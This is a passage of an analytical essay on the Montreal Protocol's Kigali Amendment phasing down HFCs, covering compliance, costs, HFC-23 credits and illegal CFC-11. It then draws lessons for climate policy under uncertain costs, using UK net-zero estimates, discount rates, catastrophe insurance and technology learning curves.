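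The limits weight each gas by its global warming potential. A country with a ceiling of 143,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent can use 100 tonnes of HFC-134a or about 212 tonnes of HFC-32, which has a potential of 675. The amendment requires a phase-down, so some use can continue indefinitely. The table shows the required cuts from each group's baseline.

| Group | First limit | Later cuts | Final cut |
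|---|---|---|---|
| Most industrial countries | 10% in 2019 | 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 85% in 2036 |
| Russia, Belarus and three Central Asian countries | 5% in 2020 | 35% in 2025, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 85% in 2036 |
| Most Article 5 countries, including China | Freeze in 2024 | 10% in 2029, 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040 | 80% in 2045 |
| Ten hot Article 5 countries, including India | Freeze in 2028 | 10% in 2032, 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042 | 85% in 2047 |

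The last group has more time because some substitutes work less well in very hot weather.

The Ozone Secretariat expects that, without the amendment, HFC emissions would grow from 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. It projects that the phase-down will prevent more than 80 billion tonnes by then. That is about a year and a half of global greenhouse gas emissions, which averaged 54.6 billion tonnes a year in 2015–2024 according to *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026). The phase-down would avoid about 0.1°C of warming by mid-century. For 2100, campaigners and officials usually say "up to 0.5°C", while the 2022 assessment gave a range of 0.3–0.5°C, as the International Ozone Commission notes.

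The estimated benefit of the Kigali Amendment also depends on the baseline. In 2022 Velders and colleagues projected that HFCs would add 0.28–0.44°C of warming by 2100 without any controls, 0.14–0.31°C under the national laws already in force, and about 0.04°C with full compliance with Kigali. Measured against existing laws, the amendment avoids roughly 0.1–0.27°C. That range probably understates its effect, because governments may have passed some of those laws after joining the amendment or in expectation of it.

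### Ratification and compliance

By November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, allAfrica reported. The 22 others include Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Libya.

All but one of the industrial countries have met their first targets, and almost all the Article 5 countries in the earlier group have met the 2024 freeze. World production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. However, the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA, 2025) found that 14 of 122 developing countries had reported consumption above their baselines. Some of those reports may be for 2023, when no limit yet applied, so there could be fewer actual violations.

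A draft of the Ozone Secretariat briefing calls the early fall in HFC use in Article 5 countries, after a peak in 2022, "a significant achievement". But the fall is partly explained by how those countries' baselines are set. The baselines depend on average HFC use in 2020–22, so governments and producers had a reason to keep volumes high until the end of 2022. They also include an allowance equal to 65% of the countries' earlier HCFC baselines, which makes the first limits easy to meet.

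China's results need the same caution. China introduced HFC quotas in 2024. According to Legal Daily (2026), officials told an anniversary meeting that the country's total production since then had been at least 1.185 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent below its treaty limits, and its total use 759 million tonnes below. By these figures China is complying comfortably, but they don't measure how much it has cut, because a generous limit produces a large gap even if nothing changes.

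The United States ratified the amendment in 2022. The American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of 2020 already required EPA to cut HFC production and consumption 85% by 2036. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to how EPA was carrying out the law (Kurt, 2026, *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*).

A month earlier, however, EPA had relaxed separate rules on which refrigerants companies may use in new equipment. SEJ's *States, NYC Sue EPA For Relaxing Climate Rule Over Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026) describes a lawsuit by 18 states, Washington, D.C., and New York City over the extra time given to commercial refrigeration. Gray's *EPA Faces New Lawsuits Over HFC Refrigerant Rule Rollback* (2026) reports that the Natural Resources Defense Council also sued.

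Parts of the industry joined them in court. A distributors' association called abandoning the original deadlines "legally flawed, economically reckless" (Slone, 2026, *HVACR Trade Groups Challenge EPA Refrigerant Rule in Federal Court*). Industry groups later asked for a quick ruling because the delay hurts manufacturers that have already invested in compliance (Cheuk, 2026, *Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback*). Alta Refrigeration, by contrast, is suing because it thinks EPA did not relax the rules enough (McKenna, 2026, *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*).

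Companies that have paid to develop a substitute lose money if the old product stays legal, so a firm schedule gives them a reason to defend it, much as it did with CFCs. The delay should also affect total HFC use less than it first appears to, because the AIM Act's overall cap still applies. If supermarkets keep buying HFCs for longer, less remains for other buyers and the price rises.

### What the HFC phase-down was expected to cost

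Negotiators had better cost figures in 2016 than in 1987. The Protocol's technology and economics panel estimated what four competing proposals would cost the Multilateral Fund.

| Proposal | Cut in Article 5 consumption (billion tonnes of CO₂ equivalent) | Cost to the Fund ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| North American countries | 76 | 3.4–5.3 |
| Island states | 75 | 4.6–7.0 |
| European Union | 53 | 5.6–8.5 |
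| India | 26 | 9.3–14.2 |

India's proposal, the slowest, would have achieved the least and cost the most. As with CFCs, a long delay would let companies build more factories that the Fund would later have to pay to convert. The final agreement was a compromise, so none of these estimates applies to it exactly.

For the United States, EPA estimated in 2021 that the phase-down would bring net benefits of about $273 billion through 2050. Nearly all of this was avoided climate damage, but the agency also expected companies and their customers to save money overall.

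No one has yet published a full ex post estimate. It is too early for one because most Article 5 countries don't have to make their first cut until 2029. The Fund has approved $174.5 million for the first stage of national plans in 91 countries, an average of under $2 million per country. The total is a small fraction of the panel's estimates, but most of the expensive factory conversions have yet to happen.

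The best early evidence comes from room air conditioners. In *HFC Phasedown Under the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, published through IGSD, Andersen, Hu and colleagues (2025) report that manufacturers are replacing the blend R-410A with R-32 (HFC-32) much faster than the amendment requires of developing countries. R-32 has about a third of R-410A's warming potential and costs less to make, and air conditioners that use it need less electricity in hot weather. The paper concludes that a faster phase-down would be cheaper for almost everyone except the makers of fluorocarbons.

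The panel's 2016 estimates support this conclusion for the Fund's costs, but the air conditioner example supports it less well. If manufacturers are switching because R-32 is cheaper, many would have switched without the amendment, so part of the saving and part of the emission cut belong in the baseline. R-32 is still an HFC, and replacing it will be harder. Propane is one candidate, but it is highly flammable, which limits how much a unit in an occupied room can safely contain.

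IGSD claims that the Fund has cut greenhouse gases for less than $0.10 a tonne, even if all the cost is attributed to climate protection. The Fund's figure is $0.07, based on 51.1 billion tonnes avoided between 1995 and 2021. The arithmetic is sound, but it counts only the Fund's spending, not what companies and consumers paid. The 1997 Canadian study forecast a cost of $72.7 billion for Article 5 countries. Dividing that by the same tonnage gives about $1.40 a tonne, 20 times the Fund's figure. This check is rough because the Canadian forecast runs to 2060, but the cuts were very cheap even at that price.

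### Paying the market price for HFC-23

HFC-23 shows how much the method of payment can matter. Factories that make HCFC-22 produce HFC-23 as an unwanted by-product, usually 1.5–4% of output. Burning it costs only about €0.20 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism let factories in developing countries earn a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent they avoided and sell it to companies and governments in industrial countries. Since Kyoto's rules gave HFC-23 a warming potential of 11,700, destroying a tonne of it earned 11,700 credits.

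For a factory with a by-product rate of 3% and a credit price of €10, each tonne of HCFC-22 brought in the following:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| HFC-23 produced | 30 kg |
| Credits for destroying it | 351 |
| Revenue from credits | €3,510 |
| Cost of destruction | about €70 |
| Profit from credits | about €3,440 |

Michael Wara, a legal scholar then at Stanford, calculated in *Nature* in 2007 that factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant. He estimated that buyers would pay about €4.7 billion for HFC-23 credits through 2012, while destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million.

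Under the Multilateral Fund's incremental-cost rule, donors would have paid roughly the €100 million. The other €4.6 billion was a transfer rather than a social cost, and China taxed away 65% of its factories' revenue to spend on climate projects. But at €10 a tonne, that €4.6 billion could have paid for cuts of another 460 million tonnes. Andersen and colleagues say that carbon trading pays for "the damage avoided", but it pays the market price, which may not match the damage.

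The credits also rewarded factories for making more waste. In the example above, raising the by-product rate from 3% to 4% would earn another €1,170 per tonne of refrigerant. A company could profit from making HCFC-22 that nobody wanted, although HCFC-22 also depletes ozone and warms the climate. The rules limited this by excluding new factories and capping both the output and the by-product rate that could earn credits, but factories still had a reason to produce up to the caps. Lambert Schneider, who studied the projects' records, found that some plants produced less HFC-23 in periods when they could not earn credits for it. The European Union banned the credits from its carbon market in 2013.

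Supporters of carbon trading can fairly reply that the market found and paid for these cuts within a few years, while the Protocol did not address HFC-23 until 2016. But a fund could have acted as quickly, since the gas came from a few known factories.

HFC-23 emissions continued after the credits ended. The Kigali Amendment requires countries to destroy HFC-23 from these factories as far as practicable. Yet Kieran Stanley and colleagues estimated from air samples that the world emitted about 15,900 tonnes in 2018, when the destruction reported by China and India implied only about 2,400. In November 2026 the parties discussed a continuing gap between reported and measured emissions. They asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

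### Illegal CFC-11

The Protocol's enforcement had already failed once for a gas it banned completely. After 2010, countries reported almost no production of CFC-11. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the amount in the air was falling more slowly than expected. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012, and concluded that new production was the likely cause.

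The Environmental Investigation Agency then found Chinese companies openly using CFC-11 to make insulating foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40–60% of the global increase to eastern China. The Multilateral Fund had paid China to close its CFC factories, but companies could still build new ones.

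China's government responded with inspections and prosecutions, and global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. The parties did not have to impose trade restrictions or withhold money. The episode is therefore good evidence that exposure can bring a country back into compliance, at least when its government wants to stay in good standing and the offenders are small firms.

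The episode is weaker evidence that the treaty can detect cheating. National reports showed nothing wrong, and scientists could locate the source only because two monitoring stations happened to be downwind. Large parts of the world still have no such station. In November 2026 the parties failed to agree on arrangements for new stations or on further measures against illegal trade.

Other emissions break no rules. Governments exempted feedstocks because they assumed that only 0.5% would escape, according to Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. The 2022 assessment found that more was escaping than expected.

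### What HFCs cannot show about carbon dioxide

The Kigali Amendment shows that governments can use the Protocol's method to limit a greenhouse gas that does not deplete ozone. They agreed on binding cuts for both rich and poor countries, and nearly nine-tenths of them have ratified the amendment. This is evidence against the critics' view that the method would work only when voters feared skin cancer.

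HFCs were well suited to the Protocol, though. They made up less than 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2020. Few companies make them, and about 91% of their emissions come from refrigeration, air conditioning and heat pumps, so a small group of engineers can review most of the uses. Governments also already had the Fund, the expert panels and the trade rules. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* raises the possibility that the Protocol is a "fluke case", since its design has been hard to copy in other industries, especially those tied to fossil fuels. Kigali does little to settle that question, because it extended the treaty to the same industry.

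The Kigali Amendment restricts refrigerants but does not require equipment to use less electricity, even though in many cooling systems generating the electricity causes more emissions than leaking refrigerant does. Officials often say that Kigali could avoid up to 1°C of warming if equipment also became more efficient, and about half of that depends on using less electricity. The Fund has set aside $100 million to help manufacturers make more efficient equipment and $40 million for low-interest loans to buyers, but no party has accepted a binding limit on the power its air conditioners use.

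## What does the ozone case imply for climate decisions under uncertain costs?

People who cite the Montreal Protocol in climate debates usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. Governments did not know what limits on CFCs would cost.
2. They adopted the limits anyway.
3. The costs proved bearable.
4. Greenhouse gases are enough like CFCs for the same approach to work.

Those who see the Montreal Protocol as a template for climate policy conclude that governments need not wait for exact cost figures before cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Two months before the Kyoto conference, DeCanio (1997) wrote in *The Economics of Climate Change* that the protocol had opened the "floodgates of technological change", and that economists did not need sharper cost estimates to know that sensible climate measures would not devastate the economy.

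Governments knew more in 1987 than the argument implies. They had no reliable total for the cost of the 50% cut, but every cost estimate for a freeze was tiny compared with the expected benefit. They did go ahead, partly for diplomatic and legal reasons. The costs also seem to have been bearable, although no one has added them all up. The highest figure critics published for the United States, $99 billion over ten years, was about 0.1% of what the country produced in that decade. This doesn't show that the costs were lower than expected, and the evidence on that is mixed.

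The comparison between the gases is the weakest part of the argument, mainly because fossil fuels are a far larger part of the economy than CFCs ever were. Few people would dispute the conclusion that governments can act without exact cost figures, since no government has them for any large policy. People disagree about how rough an estimate can be and still justify acting.

### One success, chosen afterwards

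Anyone who looks for a precedent after the event can pick one that turned out well. Suppose governments have tried 20 environmental policies with uncertain costs. An optimist thinks each had a 50% chance of proving cheap, and a pessimist thinks 10%. A policy drawn at random is five times as likely to have proved cheap if the optimist is right as if the pessimist is. But someone who searches all 20 for a cheap one will almost certainly find one if the optimist is right, and has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) even if the pessimist is right, so finding one favours the optimist by only about 1.14 to 1.

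People cite the Montreal Protocol because it succeeded, so it is closer to a hand-picked example than to a random draw. DeCanio adds a second example, the American permits for sulphur dioxide, which traded below $100 a ton in 1996 after models had predicted prices as high as $1,500. But that is also a famous success, and DeCanio notes that some of the early estimates did not allow for full trading.

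Systematic research only partly solves the problem. Fraas and colleagues describe many studies of actual costs as opportunistic, because economists study the rules they can get data on. These have often been rules for power plants, including some rules that let companies trade permits. A rule that burdened thousands of small workshops would be much harder to study.

The objection weakens the argument from ozone but does not defeat it entirely. Anyone who thinks governments can never safely set binding limits before substitutes are on sale still has to explain CFCs, because a single case can refute a universal claim. The patent evidence that regulation prompted research also still holds, because it concerns how the substitutes came about and does not depend on counting successes. But a case chosen because it succeeded is weak evidence of how likely the next attempt is to go as well.

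The ozone case illustrates at least four rules for making decisions under uncertain costs: acting if the benefits exceed the highest plausible cost, scheduling cuts that a later review can cancel, insuring against catastrophe, and setting targets to bring costs down. Each would work for the climate only under certain conditions.

### Act if the benefits exceed the highest plausible cost

Moore used this rule in 1987 when he compared a ceiling on costs with a lower bound on benefits and got a ratio of about 100 to 1. The rule works only if the cost ceiling is unlikely to be too low and the benefit estimate is unlikely to be too high. Officials also have to apply it separately to each further cut, as with CFCs.

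Britain's target of net zero emissions by 2050 is a test case. The Climate Change Committee, the government's official adviser, has worked out a detailed route to the target. Its *Supplementary analysis of the Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026) estimates that the net cost will average about £4 billion a year between 2025 and 2050, with a benefit-cost ratio of 3.3 (range 2.1 to 4.4).

That ratio is weak evidence that the target is worth reaching. Following official guidance, the Committee valued each tonne of avoided emissions at the marginal abatement cost of meeting climate targets, which rises from £281 in 2025 to £409 in 2050. It had already used the same values to choose measures, and generally left out anything more expensive. A plan of measures that cost less than £409 a tonne will show a net benefit if each tonne avoided is valued at £409, however much harm the emissions do.

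The rule requires an estimate of damage instead. The Committee cites a review by the economist Richard Tol, which implies that a tonne emitted in 2050 would cause between £72 and £945 of damage worldwide. At the Committee's growth rate of 2.2% a year, the range for 2040 is about £58 to £760.

At £4 billion a year, the average cost is roughly £16 a tonne. This assumes that the gap between baseline emissions and those on the Committee's route widens steadily from 2025 to 490 million tonnes in 2050, an average of 245 million tonnes a year. In the Committee's least favourable test, the net cost reaches 0.5% of GDP, or very roughly £15 billion a year, which is about £60 a tonne.

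| What the UK would do | Net cost per tonne | Damage avoided per tonne | Do the ranges overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to electric cars once they are cheaper to buy and run | Below zero | £58–760 | No |
| Follow the whole route to net zero, on average | £0–60 | £58–760 | Barely |
| Take the most expensive measures needed in 2050 | £205–614 | £72–945 | Almost completely |

Electric cars are in the first row because the UK Climate Change Committee expects them to become cheaper to buy than petrol cars between 2026 and 2028, according to Sustainability by Numbers' *Some key insights from the UK Climate Change Committee’s Seventh Carbon Budget*. The cost range in the last row is the official value for 2050 plus or minus 50%.

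The rule therefore justifies the cheap cuts without further research, and nearly justifies the whole programme as a package. But it does not determine whether to eliminate the last and most expensive tonnes, because their cost could be well above or well below the damage they would do. Similarly, in the ozone case, the choice of cost estimate affected only whether the deepest cut EPA considered was justified. The damage figures also count harm to the whole world, so a government that cared only about its own citizens could justify much less.

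In the Committee's totals, halving the value of carbon lowers the net benefit from £1,580 billion to £790 billion, so avoided emissions must account for all of the £1,580 billion. The other benefits, such as cheaper running costs and cleaner air, about equal the costs, at roughly £690 billion each. On these figures, the programme would break even if carbon dioxide did no harm. At Tol's lowest damage estimate, the avoided emissions are worth about £260 billion, so costs could run more than a third over the forecast before the net benefit disappeared. At his highest estimate, costs could rise almost sixfold.

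Critics think the forecast is far too low. Turver (2026), in *The Cost of Net Zero*, a briefing for the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs, notes that the Committee once expected an 80% cut in emissions to cost £1.5 trillion and now expects net zero to cost £108 billion. He attributes the fall to "heroic" assumptions about the price of renewables and other low-carbon equipment, and to low assumed costs of capital. If £1.5 trillion is right, the extra £1.4 trillion, spread evenly over the period and discounted at 3.5% a year, would add about £940 billion. The programme would still gain £640 billion at the official carbon value but would lose £680 billion at Tol's lowest estimate. The case for net zero as a whole would then depend on the size of the climate damage, and Moore's kind of reasoning would no longer be enough.

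### What the discount rate does to the result

The damage range is wide partly because a tonne of carbon dioxide does harm for so long that the choice of discount rate affects the estimate. In the invented example below, a tonne does £6 of damage a year for 200 years. The last three columns show whether avoiding that tonne is worthwhile at three different costs.

| Discount rate | Present value of damage | Cost of £50 | Cost of £150 | Cost of £400 |
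|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £518 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2% | £294 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3.5% | £171 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7% | £86 | Yes | No | No |

The £50 measure passes at every discount rate, as the ozone treaty did in EPA's tests, so officials can adopt it without agreeing on how much weight future generations deserve. They have to decide on that weight to judge the £400 measure, and a better engineering estimate would not help them much.

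The discount rate matters less when new equipment pays for itself through lower running costs, because the savings arrive within a decade or two. The Committee also tested a rate of 2.5% instead of its usual 3.5%, to allow for slower economic growth. Its benefit-cost ratios stayed between 1.8 and 5.1 across all its tests, though most of these tests used the official carbon values.

### Schedule cuts that a review can cancel

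Governments that cannot estimate the cost of a deep cut can schedule it for later and review it before it takes effect. In 1987 negotiators considered two ways of doing this. Their draft of 30 April, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library folder, contained a 20% cut that needed no further vote, followed by a further 30% on one of these terms:

- six years after the treaty took effect, if a majority of the parties voted for it;
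- eight years after, unless two-thirds of them voted against it.

Governments negotiating the Montreal Protocol considered two versions of its second cut. The automatic version would take effect two years later than the other, so they had to weigh speed against certainty. Under either version, the parties would decide four years ahead of the cut, with the help of expert reviews starting in 1990. The final treaty made the second cut automatic unless a large majority stopped it.

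The choice of default can decide the outcome. Suppose a treaty has 30 parties, and 12 want a cut while 18 do not. If the cut needs a majority, it fails because it has only 12 of the 16 votes required. If the cut happens by default and stopping it takes two-thirds, it goes ahead because the opponents have only 18 of the 20 votes they need.

The default also affects whether companies invest in substitutes. A chemical company might have to spend $100 million on a factory for a substitute that will bring in $160 million if the cut takes effect and nothing if it does not. If the cut needs a vote to proceed and the company thinks the vote has a 50% chance of passing, it expects $80 million and does not build. If the cut is automatic and the company thinks it has an 80% chance of surviving, it expects $128 million and builds. These expectations can be self-fulfilling. If companies build, reviewers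 will find substitutes already on sale, and governments will have little reason to cancel the cut. If reviewers find no substitutes, a vote to proceed will probably fail. The White House background paper noted that some companies preferred a definite decision and advance notice.

The case for requiring a vote was that no one had a good estimate of what the further 30% cut would cost. If the cut had turned out to be ruinous, just over a third of the parties could have kept everyone else bound to it. Some American agencies wanted to schedule no cuts until they had seen the results of the freeze, but the Domestic Policy Council paper warned that any later cut would then require a new protocol.

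An automatic cut is the better choice if going ahead by mistake would do less harm than stopping by mistake, and if new information will arrive before companies have to spend most of the money. Both conditions plausibly held for CFCs. But making a cut easier to cancel gives companies less reason to prepare for it.

Climate policy mostly has weaker defaults than the Montreal Protocol. Under the Paris Agreement, a government that fails to submit a new target faces no automatic cut, and because the climate parties rely on consensus, they cannot hold a reversal vote like the one in the 1987 text. British law is closer to the ozone model. It fixes the 2050 target, but Parliament votes separately on an emissions limit for each five-year period. The limit for 2038–42 was due by 30 June 2026, which gives companies almost 12 years' notice. A country could go further by having its official adviser's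 proposed limit take effect unless Parliament voted it down.

### Insure against catastrophe

Some economists doubt that anyone can add up the benefits of climate policy the way EPA did for ozone. DeCanio and Norman question whether cost-benefit analysis suits a problem that affects the whole world, including other species, for centuries. DeCanio had earlier treated climate policy as risk management. Most people would pay to get out of a lottery with equal chances of a large gain and a large loss. He thought climate change was a worse bet, since most of its likely effects are harmful.

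Orszag and Dinan likewise recommend thinking of emission cuts as insurance. They add that a country already cutting emissions can cut faster if scientists find that a dangerous threshold is near.

The table shows how much such insurance is worth if a policy would remove a 1% chance of a catastrophe and people value an income of *c* at −1/(2*c*²), a common formula for someone fairly averse to risk. Normal income is set at 1.

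| Income lost in the catastrophe | Average loss | What people would pay to remove the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25% of income | 0.4% of income |
| 75% | 0.75% of income | 6.7% of income |

Tripling the size of the disaster multiplies the value of the insurance by about 17. That value therefore depends mainly on the worst outcomes, which scientists know least about.

In a paper that circulated in 2008, the economist Martin Weitzman extended this reasoning to extreme warming. He argued that because scientists have no experience of such warming, the probability of a disaster may fall only slowly as its size increases, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. Suppose a loss of 10 has a probability of 1 in 10, a loss of 200 has 1 in 100, and a loss of 4,000 has 1 in 1,000. These outcomes add 1, 2 and 4 to the expected loss, and if the pattern continues, the total has no limit. With a thin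 tail, the probabilities might be 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and the same losses would add 1, 0.2 and 0.004. Weitzman showed that with a fat tail and the usual assumptions about risk aversion, the expected benefit of preventing climate change can be infinite.

William Nordhaus replied that Weitzman's result requires unlimited harm as well as a fat tail. If analysts cap the harm from a catastrophe, the benefit becomes finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works again. The economist Robert Pindyck found that with such a cap, a thin tail can justify more spending than a fat one. Weitzman's argument would also apply to asteroids and engineered diseases, and no society can spend most of its income on each of them. Weitzman did not take the infinite figure literally, but he thought it showed that the treatment of extreme outcomes could matter more than the discount rate.

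The critics are right that the theorem cannot determine how much to spend. But their objections do not refute the more modest point that average losses understate the value of reducing a serious risk. That point supports emissions cuts that a country can comfortably afford, provided that they reduce the risk noticeably. Most countries would struggle to meet this condition alone. Britain, for example, could eliminate all its emissions and change the chance of a catastrophe very little.

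Cutting fossil fuel use also protects a country against the more ordinary risk of fuel price shocks, whatever other countries do. When the Climate Change Committee modelled a repeat in 2040 of the 2022 rise in fuel prices, the average household's energy bill rose by 59% in the baseline but by only 4% on the route to net zero. Lempriere (2026) reported in the Carbon Brief article *CCC* that the Committee had concluded one such shock could cost as much as the whole transition. Oil and gas prices were surging at the time, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran.

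### Set a target in order to lower the cost

In this rule, the target changes the cost. It fits the ozone case well, since patents on CFC substitutes rose steeply once regulation was in place or expected. For the climate, the best evidence comes from technologies that have become cheaper as factories made more of them. Engineers describe the pattern with Wright's law:

cost after output has grown *n*-fold = original cost × *n*^−*b*

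Here *n* is cumulative output, and *b* is estimated from past data. If *b* is 0.32, each doubling of *n* lowers the cost by 20%, and ten doublings lower it by almost 90%.

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) compares 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020 with what happened. The average projected decline was 2.6% a year, and no projection was as high as 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. A system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 at the average projected rate and $54 at 6%, but it actually cost about $20.

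Part of the error arose because many models set a minimum cost, and actual solar prices repeatedly fell below it. Way and colleagues think modellers added these minimums to stop their models from projecting implausibly fast solar construction.

The price of electric car batteries also fell much faster than in the Climate Change Committee's early projections. The Committee reports a fall of 77% between 2015 and 2025, or about 14% a year. In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) finds that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the most important clean technologies.

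Other forecasts have been too optimistic. In 2016, EDF, the French company building the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station in England, expected it to cost £18 billion. By 2024 its estimate had risen to £31–35 billion, with both figures in 2015 prices. The Kemper power station in Mississippi was meant to capture carbon dioxide from coal. Its cost rose from under $3 billion to about $7.5 billion before the owner gave up on the coal technology in 2017. The problem goes beyond the management of these two projects. Way and colleagues note that nuclear power has become more expensive over time, and that carbon capture has become no cheaper in 50 years of commercial use.

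They also found that most technologies do not get steadily cheaper after allowing for inflation. Solar panels and batteries are exceptions, so a list of climate successes drawn from them has the same selection problem as the ozone case. One plausible explanation is that factories make panels and battery cells by the million and can improve each batch, while a nuclear power station is a huge construction project that builders rarely repeat in the same form. A target that forces companies to use a technology that does not get steadily cheaper may only make people pay more for it.

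Way and colleagues tried to allow for this by using a forecasting method that earlier studies had tested on 50 technologies. Those studies made about 6,000 forecasts of past costs, each using only the data available at the time, and the errors were about as large as the method predicted. Way and colleagues used the method to compare replacing fossil fuels by about 2050 with keeping the present energy sources. They estimated that the fast change would save about $12 trillion at a discount rate of 1.4% and $5 trillion at 5%, without counting climate damage, and that it had roughly an 80% chance of being cheaper. A version that relies mainly on nuclear power would cost $25 trillion more than keeping the present system.

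If these results are right, most of the energy transition passes the strictest version of Moore's test, since it would save money even if it had no climate benefits. There is still a one in five chance that it would cost more. The study also leaves out farming and other non-energy emissions, and Way and colleagues chose how fast each technology would spread instead of predicting it. If planning disputes or a shortage of grid connections slowed construction, the savings would be later and smaller.

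### Britain's falling estimates

The Climate Change Committee's estimates have fallen much as supporters of the ozone analogy would expect.

| Year of estimate | Target for 2050 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 80% cut | 1–2% of GDP in 2050 |
| 2020 | Net zero | Less than 1% of GDP a year |
| 2025 | Net zero | About 0.2% of GDP a year |
| 2026 | Net zero, under ten alternative assumptions | 0–0.5% of GDP a year |

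The 2008 figure comes from *The costs of tackling climate change keep on falling*, an NZ Herald article by Adair Turner, the Committee's first chair. The 2020 figure comes from the Institute for Government's *Paying for net zero*. The fall between 2020 and 2025 was 73%, according to Sustainability by Numbers.

All four figures are forecasts. They show that the Committee has become more optimistic, as EPA did about CFCs between 1988 and 1993, but they do not show what the transition has cost so far. They are also not directly comparable, because the 2008 figure is for a single year and the later ones are averages. The baseline has changed too. The 2025 estimate counts only the extra cost of further action from that year, so it leaves out what Britain had already spent on wind farms and other measures. The estimate can therefore fall without anything becoming cheaper.

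Offshore wind shows how quickly a cost trend can change. Turner wrote that its costs had fallen by 60% in five years, while the Committee assumed a further fall of only 11% over the next 30. He bet that in 12 years the estimate would again look too pessimistic. The Committee reported that by 2026 prices in the latest government auction were 55% below those in the first, but acknowledged that investment costs had recently risen. The 60% and 55% figures do not measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that most of the fall had happened by the time Turner made his bet.

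Higher cost estimates often differ in what they include. Philip Hammond, then Britain's finance minister, warned in 2019 that net zero would cost more than £1 trillion. An LSE commentary objected that he had ignored the benefits and the official finding that the net cost would be much lower. *Risks around the estimates of climate change mitigation costs*, by the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the government's budget watchdog, notes that the OBR's central estimates exclude healthcare savings from cleaner air. They also assume that the transition has no direct effect on productivity, although it could raise or lower it.

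### The case for waiting

A government can accept most of this and still prefer to wait. Climate damage depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide in the air, and a few years' emissions add only a little to it. If warming proves mild, a government would also struggle to recover money spent on measures such as wind farms, or to reopen flooded coal mines. Orszag and Dinan cite Pindyck's work, which treats irreversible costs as a reason to wait, just as irreversible damage is a reason to act early. While a government waits, scientists learn more, people become richer, and low-carbon equipment gets cheaper.

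The falling price of clean equipment is usually an argument for acting, but it also supports delay. Suppose a machine costs £1,000, avoids one tonne of emissions a year and never wears out. If its price falls by 10% a year, it will cost £590 in five years. Ignoring interest, a buyer who waits saves £410 and emits five extra tonnes, so waiting is the better choice if a tonne does less than £82 of damage. Published estimates of the damage per tonne range from below £82 to above it.

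The calculation assumes that the price will fall whether or not anyone buys the machine, but under Wright's law it falls because people buy it. If everyone waits, the machine still costs £1,000 after five years, and each of them has emitted five more tonnes without saving any money. One small country can gain by letting others buy first, but the world as a whole cannot. Way and colleagues admit that past data cannot easily distinguish Wright's law from the alternative that costs simply fall with time, because output and time have risen together. They prefer Wright's law because it is hard to believe that effort makes no difference. The ozone record also suggests that effort matters, since DuPont stopped its research on substitutes when regulation seemed unlikely.

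Waiting also limits later choices. Large energy plants last 25 to 50 years, so owners replace about 2–4% of them each year. During a five-year delay they would replace 10–20%, and any new plants that burn fossil fuels would then run for decades or have to close early. Choosing clean equipment when the old plant wears out avoids the expense of early closure.

The argument for acting before costs are known is much weaker for measures such as capturing carbon dioxide from the air. These may cost more than the damage they prevent, and it is not clear that building more plants will make them cheap. A government can pay for research and trial plants now and decide on large-scale use at a scheduled review.
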